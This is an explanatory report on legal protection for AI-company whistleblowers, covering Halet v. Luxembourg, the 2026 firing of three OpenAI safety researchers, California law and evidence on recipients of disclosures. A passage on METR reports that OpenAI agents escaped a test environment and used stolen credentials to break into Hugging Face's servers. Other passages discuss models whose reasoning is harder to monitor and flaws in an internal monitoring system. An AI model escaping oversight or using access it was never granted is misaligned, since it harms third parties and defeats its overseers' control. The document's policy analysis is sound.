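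Section 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* would not require her to have told the company or to fear retaliation or a cover-up. But the failure must be exceptionally serious, and one missing test probably is not, unless she has other evidence that the model is dangerous. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and here the tribunal must pay particular attention to who receives it, which again favors a discreet nonprofit over a newspaper.

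Under British law, an employee dismissed for a protected disclosure can claim compensation without an upper limit. Contract terms that would prevent protected disclosures are void, so the clause against criticism in the contracts of some Google DeepMind staff in London cannot stop them from making one. The clause might still cover criticism that reveals none of the failures listed in the law.

The weakness of the British approach is that the engineer learns whether her choice was reasonable only after she has made it, and perhaps after she has lost her job. She can reduce this risk by talking to a legal adviser first, since the law protects that conversation almost unconditionally.

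### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Britain and every EU member state are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights explained when the Convention protects an employee who goes outside official channels.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist 14 corporate tax returns and two covering letters after another employee, Antoine Deltour, leaked documents showing how multinational companies obtained very favorable tax agreements in the country (the LuxLeaks affair). PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 because it thought the harm to PwC outweighed the public's interest in documents that revealed little new. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by twelve votes to five and ordered Luxembourg to pay him €15,000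 in damages, plus costs.

The court weighed six factors it first set out in *Guja v. Moldova* in 2008. The table shows how it applied them to Halet and how they might apply to the engineer if the company dismissed her for telling a nonprofit in confidence.

| Factor | Halet | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | Going to the media was the only realistic way to raise the alarm | She could try her manager or a regulator first |
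| Public interest | Strong, because the documents informed a debate about tax avoidance | Strongest if the law required the test |
| Authenticity | The documents were genuine | She saw the empty folder but should check for a similar test |
| Harm caused | Harm to PwC and its clients, theft of data and a breach of professional secrecy | Probably small if she leaves out trade secrets and the nonprofit tells nobody |
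| Good faith | He did not act for profit or to hurt PwC | She should have no grudge or hope of gain |
| Severity of the punishment | Dismissal and a criminal conviction | Dismissal |

The European Court of Human Rights normally expects employees to report inside their organization first, but in Halet v. Luxembourg it made an exception that could matter for AI. The tax practices Halet disclosed were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so complaining to his managers would have achieved nothing. The court held that in such a case an employee may go directly to an outside channel, including the media where necessary.

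The engineer may not benefit much from this exception, because skipping a promised test is a lapse that managers could correct. A colleague might benefit more if he objected to something the company does openly and legally, such as training more capable models before anyone knows how to control them. But the public interest would carry less weight in his case, because the court gives the most weight to disclosures of illegal acts, less to those of legal but reprehensible conduct, and the least to those of merely controversial matters.

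Four of the dissenting judges objected to including controversial matters. They argued that almost anything can provoke a public debate, so neither employees nor prosecutors could tell in advance what the Convention protects. This objection has some force because reasonable people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but it matters less for the engineer, who is reporting a specific failure and perhaps a breach of the law.

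The court in *Halet* did not decide whether a nonprofit is an acceptable recipient. But it protected a leak to a journalist, and a confidential conversation with experts does less harm, so the engineer has a good argument that a nonprofit qualifies. The Convention binds governments rather than companies, however, so she would first have to sue her employer in a national court and ask that court to follow the judgment. Halet won his case about ten years after he gave the journalist the documents.

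## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over contacts with outside experts

On or shortly before October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that they had followed company norms and that working with outside safety organizations was part of their jobs. The case shows that employees can be dismissed after talking to outside evaluators, who know more about AI developers than most other independent recipients of disclosures do.

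### METR and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

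METR was also testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer, together with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), this pilot ran from July 21 to August 11.

Work like this requires company staff to explain their systems to outsiders. In their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along.

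The three also shared an interest in keeping models' reasoning readable. Many advanced models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reviewer can sometimes spot a dangerous plan in them. In a paper they co-wrote in July 2025, the three argued that reading these steps helps to detect risks but is imperfect and may be fragile. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on getting several companies to commit to preserving readable reasoning.

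On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three researchers deny being the source and say the article undermined their own work on limiting such designs.

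### The phones and the Signal chats

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 22 that OpenAI's security staff had called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its internal model designs. The company considered Signal an unapproved channel, but told the Journal that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

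The details about Signal and the phones come from the Journal's reporting. Neither OpenAI's public statement of October 9 nor the researchers' letter mentions them. The subject of the messages is also unclear. Messages about the monitoring pilot, in which Redwood was taking part, would look more like ordinary work than messages describing Astra's design. Any messages that had already disappeared could not help OpenAI establish what the researchers told Greenblatt or help the researchers prove their innocence.

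### What each side says

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, without naming anyone. It later named the three researchers based on anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the Journal that the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". A week later, the three confirmed their names and addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee.

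They describe three different situations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
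- Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organizations. According to the letter, he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the person who received it or the rule it says each researcher broke.

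Both sides agree that the three researchers worked on safety and that OpenAI dismissed them after an investigation, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and about the company's motive. The researchers told NPR that the stated reasons were pretexts (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI has a reasonable case even if none of the three meant any harm. A contract with METR can specify what METR may see and must keep secret, but it would not cover a private chat with a researcher at another organization. Competitors would like to know how Astra works, and employees campaigning for a policy may misjudge which details are harmless. If they use disappearing messages, the company cannot check what they disclosed. OpenAI has had other reasons to worry about secrecy. In a separate case, Free Press Journal reported that the authorities arrested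 an OpenAI engineer who was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

The researchers can reply that the company gave them this work and then punished them for doing it. Korbak could hardly serve as METR's technical contact without telling METR things that were not public. The researchers deny having shared confidential information with outsiders, but they presumably mean that they did not share it without permission. People also turn on disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so the setting is weak evidence of a leak.

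The dispute depends largely on whether the policies were as clear as OpenAI says. A company can have a clear general rule about secrets but no settled procedure for an investigation unlike any it has run before. In their letter, the researchers appeal mainly to good faith and the norms of the time, and mention no written permission for particular contacts. OpenAI could resolve part of the dispute by publishing the rules that applied in August and September, without revealing what the three had shared.

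The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The letter also contains some evidence for OpenAI's denial that it punished people for their views. The researchers write that they could disagree openly, and that 394 employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. A company that tolerated so much dissent is less likely to have dismissed three people just for holding such opinions, but it may have been less tolerant of employees who discussed their concerns with outsiders.

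Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to. An OpenAI engineer who wants to avoid dismissal can't tell from the company's statements whether the risk comes from using Signal, talking to Redwood, or saying too much to an evaluator the company has hired.

### The letter from House Democrats

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman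 to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, but a committee can by issuing a subpoena.

The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had dismissed them "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". OpenAI denies that this was the reason, and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

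The lawmakers also described two unnamed employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that the executives had defended quick testing as necessary to keep releases on schedule. The employees' warning looks more like conventional whistleblowing, since they reported a specific failure to people who could correct it.

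### How California law might apply

The table assumes that California law governed the three researchers' jobs. It separates what they told outsiders from any concerns they raised inside OpenAI.

| | SB 53 | Labor Code section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Were they covered employees? | Probably | Yes |
| Was the subject protected? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Was METR a protected recipient? | Probably not | Probably not |
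| Was Greenblatt a protected recipient? | No | No |
| Were OpenAI's executives protected recipients? | Yes, if they had authority over the researchers or were covered employees who could investigate or correct the problem | Yes, if they had authority over the researchers or could investigate or correct the problem |

SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, Balesni ran tests for misaligned behavior, and Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. All three probably qualify, though OpenAI might have stronger grounds to dispute this for Wang, who was a program manager. Section 1102.5 covers employees in any role.

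The subject of their disclosures is harder to assess because nobody has published them. A general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor may not describe the "specific and substantial" danger of a catastrophe that SB 53 requires. Evidence that OpenAI had broken a monitoring promise in its own safety framework would be more likely to qualify, since breaking the promise could violate SB 53 and so bring the disclosure under both SB 53 and section 1102.5. A report about the Hugging Face breach might also qualify under section 1102.5 because breaking into servers with stolen credentials is normally a crime, although it is unclear who commits it when AI agents do so without instructions.

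The biggest problem for a claim based on the outside contacts is who received the information. Both laws protect reports to a fellow employee who has authority to investigate. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, but METR's staff were not OpenAI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it, might cover reports to METR but not a personal chat with Greenblatt.

The researchers would have a better chance if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for concerns they raised internally. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. If one of them told an executive about a suspected violation of law, section 1102.5 could protect that report, even if making it was part of the job. If the report came on or after July 3, within 90 days of a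 dismissal on October 1, California's SB 497 would create a presumption of retaliation that OpenAI would have to rebut.

OpenAI would then rely on whatever its investigation found. In a claim under SB 53, it would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, so it would need to be much more specific than it has been in public. If it proved, for example, that a researcher had sent Astra's design to an outsider, it could win even if the researcher had also made a protected report.

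If the three researchers made no protected report, OpenAI may not have needed a good reason to dismiss them, because California lets employers dismiss most staff at will. They could be right about every fact in their letter and still have no claim under either law. Unlike typical whistleblowers, they mainly defend themselves by saying that their work with outside experts was authorized and routine. That would make the dismissals unfair, but it would not by itself make their conversations reports of wrongdoing.

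### Outside evaluators as recipients

METR has the "relevant expertise" that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted in an independent organization. An engineer who reported a skipped hacking test to METR would not have to explain what the test measures. If METR had already examined the company's systems, it could also compare her account with its own findings, which a lawyer or an expert recruited by Third Opinion could not do.

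However, an evaluator learns much of this only because the company gives it access. In the monitoring pilot, METR reported vulnerabilities in an earlier version of OpenAI's system. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting the version in use, and METR said it had not evaluated that claim. An employee who knew that a patch had failed would want to tell METR, but OpenAI's policies would determine whether she was allowed to.

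The company can also give the evaluator less access next time, or replace it. The researchers worry that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors may examine. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to handle an employee's tip cautiously. It may also have promised the company confidentiality, which could stop it from taking the tip to a regulator.

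An employee who deals with an evaluator as part of the job has little anonymity. If a company appoints one person to answer METR's technical questions and METR suddenly asks about an empty results folder, managers will suspect that person first, even if someone else supplied the tip.

### Anonymous surveys and private interviews

Employees could speak to an evaluator more safely if it routinely heard from many of them. One proposal is to include anonymous surveys and private interviews in third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside organization checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Employees would not have to approach the reviewer, and taking part would not mark anyone as a complainant.

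Suppose a reviewer surveys 400 technical employees at the engineer's company, asking whether they know of any model released in the past year without a test that the framework required. Three of the five people who know about the skipped test answer yes. Without telling the company about these answers, the reviewer asks for the complete test results of every model released that year. This reveals the missing results, but the company cannot tell from the request which model prompted it or whether anyone had complained.

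Interviews would let the reviewer ask follow-up questions, but the reviewer would have to choose people carefully. If it interviewed only those who seemed likely to know about the test, the company could use the interview schedule as a list of suspects. If it picked 40 of the 400 at random, it would have about a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the five all belonged to a group of 40, the reviewer could offer each of the five a private conversation by interviewing the whole group.

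The reviewer should run the survey on its own systems and avoid reporting results for very small teams, because a result such as "three people in cybersecurity testing answered yes" could identify an engineer almost as surely as her name would. Interviews would be confidential rather than anonymous. The company would also have to promise in writing that employees may answer the reviewer's questions, even if that means sharing confidential information, and that it will not try to find out what anyone said.

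Such a promise would give employees the clear permission Korbak and Balesni apparently lacked. But a company that broke it might face only a contract dispute with the reviewer, since neither California law lists outside reviewers as recipients. An annual review would also come too late for an engineer who wanted to stop an imminent release. And employees would have to trust a reviewer hoping for another contract the next year to follow up on an awkward answer.

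### "Employee-like access"

On September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", according to Korbak and colleagues. They urged OpenAI to keep that promise. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. By October 23, it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and planned to share details in the coming weeks, EconoTimes reported.

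An evaluator with access like an employee's might find the empty results folder on its own. If it didn't, the engineer could tell it where to look instead of copying documents and risking an accusation of theft. Its findings would then depend on records it had permission to read rather than on her credibility.

But giving an evaluator access to files does not give employees permission to talk to it. If OpenAI's security staff can see which folders an evaluator opens and whom it messages on company systems, they may still be able to work out who tipped it off. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The contracts could do part of this by letting any employee speak to the evaluator privately, without a manager's approval, and by naming a channel that OpenAI's security staff cannot read.

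## Whether independent recipients protect insiders better than regulators or the press

To find out which recipient protects insiders best, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar people who took similar concerns to a nonprofit, a regulator or a newspaper. Nobody appears to have published such a study about AI or any other industry. The closest is a British study of 868 whistleblowers, hardly any of whom went to the press. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked closely with outside safety experts, but they might not have been safer talking to a regulator or a reporter.

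### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most of them, using interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions about each. They gave a range when the sources left an answer unclear. For example, they report retaliation in 57 to 67% of cases because 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered it and another three may have.

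Between 20 and 30% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied lost their jobs unjustly, and between 13 and 23% received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17 to 30%. Half first reported inside the organization and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker grouped all outsiders together, including regulators and journalists, so we cannot tell from their figures which was safest. They also did not count how many people sought advice, but they recommend that a government whistleblower office offer it, because many of the people they studied seemed too distressed to make good decisions.

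Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four gave their information to journalists or to WikiLeaks, and two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. That is a high rate, but one more or one fewer exposure would change it by 25 percentage points. The sample includes no known case of someone who sought anonymity when reporting to a regulator or a nonprofit.

Beri and Baker warn that they sampled only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Such a sample leaves out most of the people who matter for this comparison. If a nonprofit quietly helped a hundred people settle their concerns and a newspaper made ten others famous, the sample would include only the ten. The study therefore cannot show whether any recipient makes success more likely, and its low rate of anonymity probably doesn't hold for whistleblowers in general.

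### Callers to a British advice line

The records of Public Concern at Work, a British charity now called Protect, cover less famous people. The charity opened an advice line for whistleblowers in 1993, according to its *Whistleblowing the inside story*. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) analyzed the advisers' notes on 1,000 people who called in 2009 and 2010, of whom 868 had already raised their concern with someone. For each caller's first four attempts to raise the concern, they recorded whom the caller told, how managers reacted and what happened to the wrongdoing.

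The table shows how often callers said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they expected a serious investigation. "Other outside body" includes professional bodies and nonprofits, but also the police and members of Parliament.

| Recipient | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
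| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
| Media | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Regulators and other outside bodies did much better than managers. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also conclude that regulators were more effective than other outside bodies, because callers' results with regulators improved from the first attempt to the third while their results with other bodies got worse. However, the numbers are too small to support much of a ranking. Across all three attempts, callers gave a hopeful account of 41 out of 69 reports to regulators (59%) and 31 out of 57 reports to other bodies (54%). In most of these cases, they hoped for a good investigation. Callers said the wrongdoing had stopped after two reports to regulators and five to other bodies.

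The evidence on retaliation is even thinner, because the notes mention management's reaction to the first attempt in only 331 cases. In 29% of these the employer fired the caller, in 64% it did something less drastic, such as demoting or ostracizing them, and in 7% it was supportive. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no convincing difference between people who had gone to a regulator and those who had gone to another outside body.

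Earlier studies suggest that whistleblowers who report outside their organization suffer more retaliation than those who report only internally. But many report outside only after their employer has started to punish them, so the outside report may not be the cause. A 1998 study of 33 dismissed whistleblowers found that those who had reported internally tended to lose their jobs immediately, while those who had reported outside lost them later. Since everyone in that study had been dismissed, it cannot show which group was more likely to be dismissed.

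Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) records 3,589 new cases in 2025, and 71% of whistleblowers told the charity that they had been victimized, suspended, dismissed or forced to resign after speaking up. This doesn't mean that Protect's advice fails, because in the older sample only 5% of people called before raising their concern with anyone, and people whose employers had fixed the problem had little reason to call at all. To measure the effect of its advice, Protect would have to compare its callers with similar workers who never called.

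### Insiders at AI companies

AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. This is not a success rate, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect and its collection could not include concerns that nobody heard about. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

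The six people fared very differently, even when they took similar routes. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, first internally and then to regulators and the public. According to AIWI, his reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles and he won two legal cases, but he received only about £10,000 and has not found another job. Shane Jones raised concerns inside Microsoft about an image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures, then took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. He still works at Microsoft. Timnit Gebru, a researcher at Google, had her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of language models, but executives blocked it and pushed her out.

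The sixteen anonymous cases show what the press can achieve. In August 2025, Reuters used a document from an anonymous employee to report that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* recounts that Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, and that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. That April, eight people had told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. METR backed up their account. Their concern was similar to that of the engineer who found the empty results folder, but they could share the risk among eight people.

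AIWI calls these sources anonymous because the public doesn't know their names. Reporters usually know who their sources are, so most of the disclosures were probably confidential rather than anonymous. Some of the sources were Pentagon officials or other federal workers, not employees of AI companies. AIWI does not say how many of the sources were identified or punished by their employers, so the cases are better evidence of the press's reach than of how safe it is for sources.

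AIWI classifies the disclosure routes in all 22 cases as internal, regulatory or public, and lists no nonprofit as a recipient. Three of the six named whistleblowers are known to have had legal support. News coverage rarely mentions good advisers, so nonprofits may have helped in other cases without anyone reporting it.

### What AI employees expect

AIWI has also surveyed employees of leading AI companies, sharing links through its own network and issuing a public call for responses. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that about half had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk, and that more than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that all respondents were "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

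Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, which makes the 100% hard to interpret. If ten randomly chosen employees all gave that answer, up to about 26% of employees could still have confidence in the government, at the 95% level. With a hundred respondents, the limit would be about 3%. AIWI's respondents were not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. Respondents who distrust the government also may not trust nonprofits, since hardly any of them knew of one. Koch said some thought their only option for an important problem was to go straight to a journalist.

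A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, asks employees of six AI companies about their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It includes questions that only someone who works at such a company is likely to answer correctly, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report, but none appears among the items dated between November 2025 and July 2026 in its *Publications*.

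### The three recipients on five counts

Without a direct comparison, an insider has to judge each recipient by what it can do and what the law provides. The table gives a rough assessment for an American employee. Lawyers differ from other independent recipients on two of the table's criteria.

| | Independent recipient | Regulator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of identification | Low while it only gives advice | Rises when it contacts the company | Rises when it asks for comment or publishes |
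| Protection after identification | Weak, though privilege covers conversations with a lawyer | Strongest, if the law covers the concern | Weak |
| Technical competence | High at outside evaluators, uneven elsewhere | Often low, but growing | Depends on the reporter |
| Power to investigate or stop a danger | None | Can demand evidence, sue or impose fines where a law applies | Cannot compel anyone, but publicity can |
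| Safety of secrets | Good with a lawyer, otherwise depends on the group | Fairly good, though agencies may share reports | Depends on what the reporter agrees to leave out |

A nonprofit that only gives advice is unlikely to expose the engineer, because it never contacts her employer, but it also does nothing about the missing test. Any recipient that acts on her report gives the company a reason to look for a source. A regulator with the right powers can hide the tip by asking for the results of every test that year. A reporter usually has to publish something specific, and OpenAI's security staff have used published articles to look for leakers.

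If the company identifies an insider, she is best protected if she told a regulator about a violation of law, though the law may still fail to protect her. According to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, most of the whistleblowers who took part in research on Britain's legal framework felt that their employer had victimized them, and people often misunderstood how to qualify for protection.

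Nonprofits' technical advantage over regulators may shrink. Ganz and Koch wrote in November 2025 that California's government had barely any expertise in AI, but the attorney general's office was hiring a specialist. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* suggests letting agencies consult independent experts quickly. The engineer would then need to tell only the agency about the skipped test, and an outside evaluator could examine it on the agency's behalf.

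### What an independent recipient does better

The best reason to have independent recipients is that employees need advice before they report. Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct and later reached a settlement. A friend happened to know a lawyer with some background in whistleblowing. The employee had also happened to use the word "fraud", as Koch recalled it, in internal emails, which helped show a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law. An employee who called an adviser first would not have to rely on such luck. Talking to the adviser gives the employee no legal protection, but the adviser can help them write to a manager or regulator in a way that qualifies for it.

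Independent recipients can also help when nobody has broken a law. A regulator may have to tell an employee that her concern falls outside its powers, and she may have no protection for asking. A nonprofit can discuss whether the danger is real, how other developers handle it and who inside the company could change the decision.

Some employees may also want a recipient that is independent of the government. In early 2026, according to AIWI, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and a senior official threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. An Anthropic engineer who objected to such uses might reasonably hesitate to tell a federal agency. In 2025, Reuters reported that Trump officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using xAI's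 chatbot Grok to scan staff messages for hostility to Musk or the president. The agency denied it.

This is an argument for giving insiders a choice of recipients, including several governments. A state attorney general or the European AI Office would have been less involved in the Pentagon's dispute. Nonprofits are not neutral either. Some campaign on AI policy, and an insider who disagrees with them may prefer to report to a civil servant.

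### What it cannot do

Independent recipients lack regulators' power to make a company produce documents. The SEC's whistleblower program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. But regulators do not always have time to use their powers. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and one estimate puts the staff who sift them at 30 to 50 people, or 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but each might take weeks of technical work to check.

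A nonprofit also usually has no duty to act. European authorities have deadlines for giving feedback, but a nonprofit can drop a case because it runs out of money or finds the case too difficult. An engineer might also feel that she has done her part once a sympathetic expert has listened to her, even though nobody who could order the test knows that it is missing.

An insider who reports to a nonprofit also has a weaker legal position, because the American laws that protect reports to managers and officials do not list nonprofits. Legislators could change this. No AI nonprofit is a legally prescribed recipient, but the NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, has been one since 2014, according to NSPCC's *Whistleblowing Helpline Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025). A worker who tells the NSPCC about a danger to a child has the same kind of protection as one who tells a regulator.

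Security varies between groups, and it matters more at Psst, which stores detailed reports, than at Third Opinion. A company can also put legal pressure on a small organization more easily than on a government. In 2025, OpenAI sent broad subpoenas to more than seven nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding and their discussions of SB 53, and one of them lost its insurance coverage, according to AIWI. Those groups were advocates rather than whistleblower services, but a service that kept reports would have more to lose from a subpoena.

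### What publicity can do and what it costs

Public disclosure can be much faster than a regulator and reach far more people. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on X that AI could end humanity, the site counted more than 115 million views of his post within days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said this showed he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and the financial sacrifice may have made him more believable.

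Coxon's post set out a broad view of the technology, according to Axios. An employee can publish such a warning without revealing a trade secret, and can do so with others. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 as concern grew, according to Fortune (2026). But nobody can learn from a general warning which test to check. The engineer could get public attention for the skipped test only by giving details that her employer might call confidential and that only five people know.

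### Using several recipients in turn

Insiders often go to more than one recipient. Among the 868 callers that Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied, 56% had raised their concern more than once. Of the 93 people whose last known recipient was a regulator, only 18 had gone there directly. Most of the others had tried a manager first. Of the 65 who ended with another outside body, 11 had gone there directly and three had come from a regulator.

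The AI cases follow a similar pattern. Most of the whistleblowers were deciding which recipient to try next more than which one to trust. Four of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection first reported inside the company, and five of the six eventually used both official and public channels. Haugen's lawyers helped her go to the SEC, Congress and a newspaper.

The order still matters, because raising a concern openly can make a later anonymous report easy to trace. Internal hotlines and compliance offices usually promise confidentiality, but Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that most people who used them had already told a manager. When an investigation began, the manager could guess who had made the report. The same would happen to the engineer if she argued with her manager about the test on Monday and wrote anonymously to the attorney general on Friday. If she wants to stay anonymous,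 she has to decide that before she first discusses the test at work.

An independent adviser is therefore most useful at the beginning, though few people consult one then. The engineer could ask an expert a general question about skipped tests and ask a lawyer whether her company's safety framework makes skipping this one a legal matter. If it does, she could report it to her manager or the attorney general with some legal protection, and go to the press only if both ignored her. These steps take time, so if the company planned to release the model on Friday, she might have to go straight to the person who could delay it.

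If the lawyer concludes that no law required the test, the attorney general may be unable to act and section 1102.5 will not protect her. The nonprofit can tell her how worried to be, but only her employer can run the test. She would have to persuade her employer herself or risk her job by going public.

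## What the law would have to add for independent recipients

Legislators could give the engineer another option by protecting her if she tells a nonprofit about the skipped test. American law has done something similar in medicine since 2005. It protects hospital staff who report errors to certain private organizations and keeps most of those reports out of court.

### Four protections

An independent channel needs four legal protections. The table shows what the engineer's company could do if a law gave her only three of them.

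| Protection left out | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Anti-retaliation protection for reports to the recipient | Dismiss her as soon as it learned of the report |
| Immunity from confidentiality and trade secret claims | Wait until she left, then sue her for breaking her contract |
| Protection of the recipient's files from subpoenas | Demand the files in a lawsuit and find out who had written to the nonprofit |
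| Protection of the recipient and its experts from suit | Sue the nonprofit for receiving trade secrets until it ran out of money |

A former employee has no job to lose, so she depends mainly on the immunity. An anonymous employee depends on the recipient's files staying confidential, and needs the other protections if they are disclosed. Experts who fear a lawsuit may refuse to read reports, and then the nonprofit can't tell the employee whether the missing test matters.

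The protections can also conflict. If the law sealed the nonprofit's files completely, an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to use her report as proof that she had made it.

Existing law covers some of this for people who go to a lawyer or an official, but not for those who go to a nonprofit.

### How the Patient Safety Act works

Under U.S. Congress' *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2005), the Secretary of Health and Human Services keeps a list of patient safety organizations (PSOs). These are private or public bodies that analyze reports of medical errors and advise hospitals on how to prevent them. To join the list, an organization must certify that it meets several criteria:

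- Its main activity is improving patient safety and the quality of care.
- It has qualified staff, including licensed or certified medical professionals.
- It has procedures for keeping reports confidential and secure.
- It will have contracts with more than one health care provider in every two-year period.
- It is not part of a health insurer.

A PSO must also disclose its financial ties to the providers it works with, and the Secretary publishes a finding on whether it can do the work fairly. The PSO must certify again every three years. The Secretary can remove a PSO after giving it a hearing and time to correct the problem. The removed PSO must then transfer the reports it holds to another PSO, return them or destroy them.

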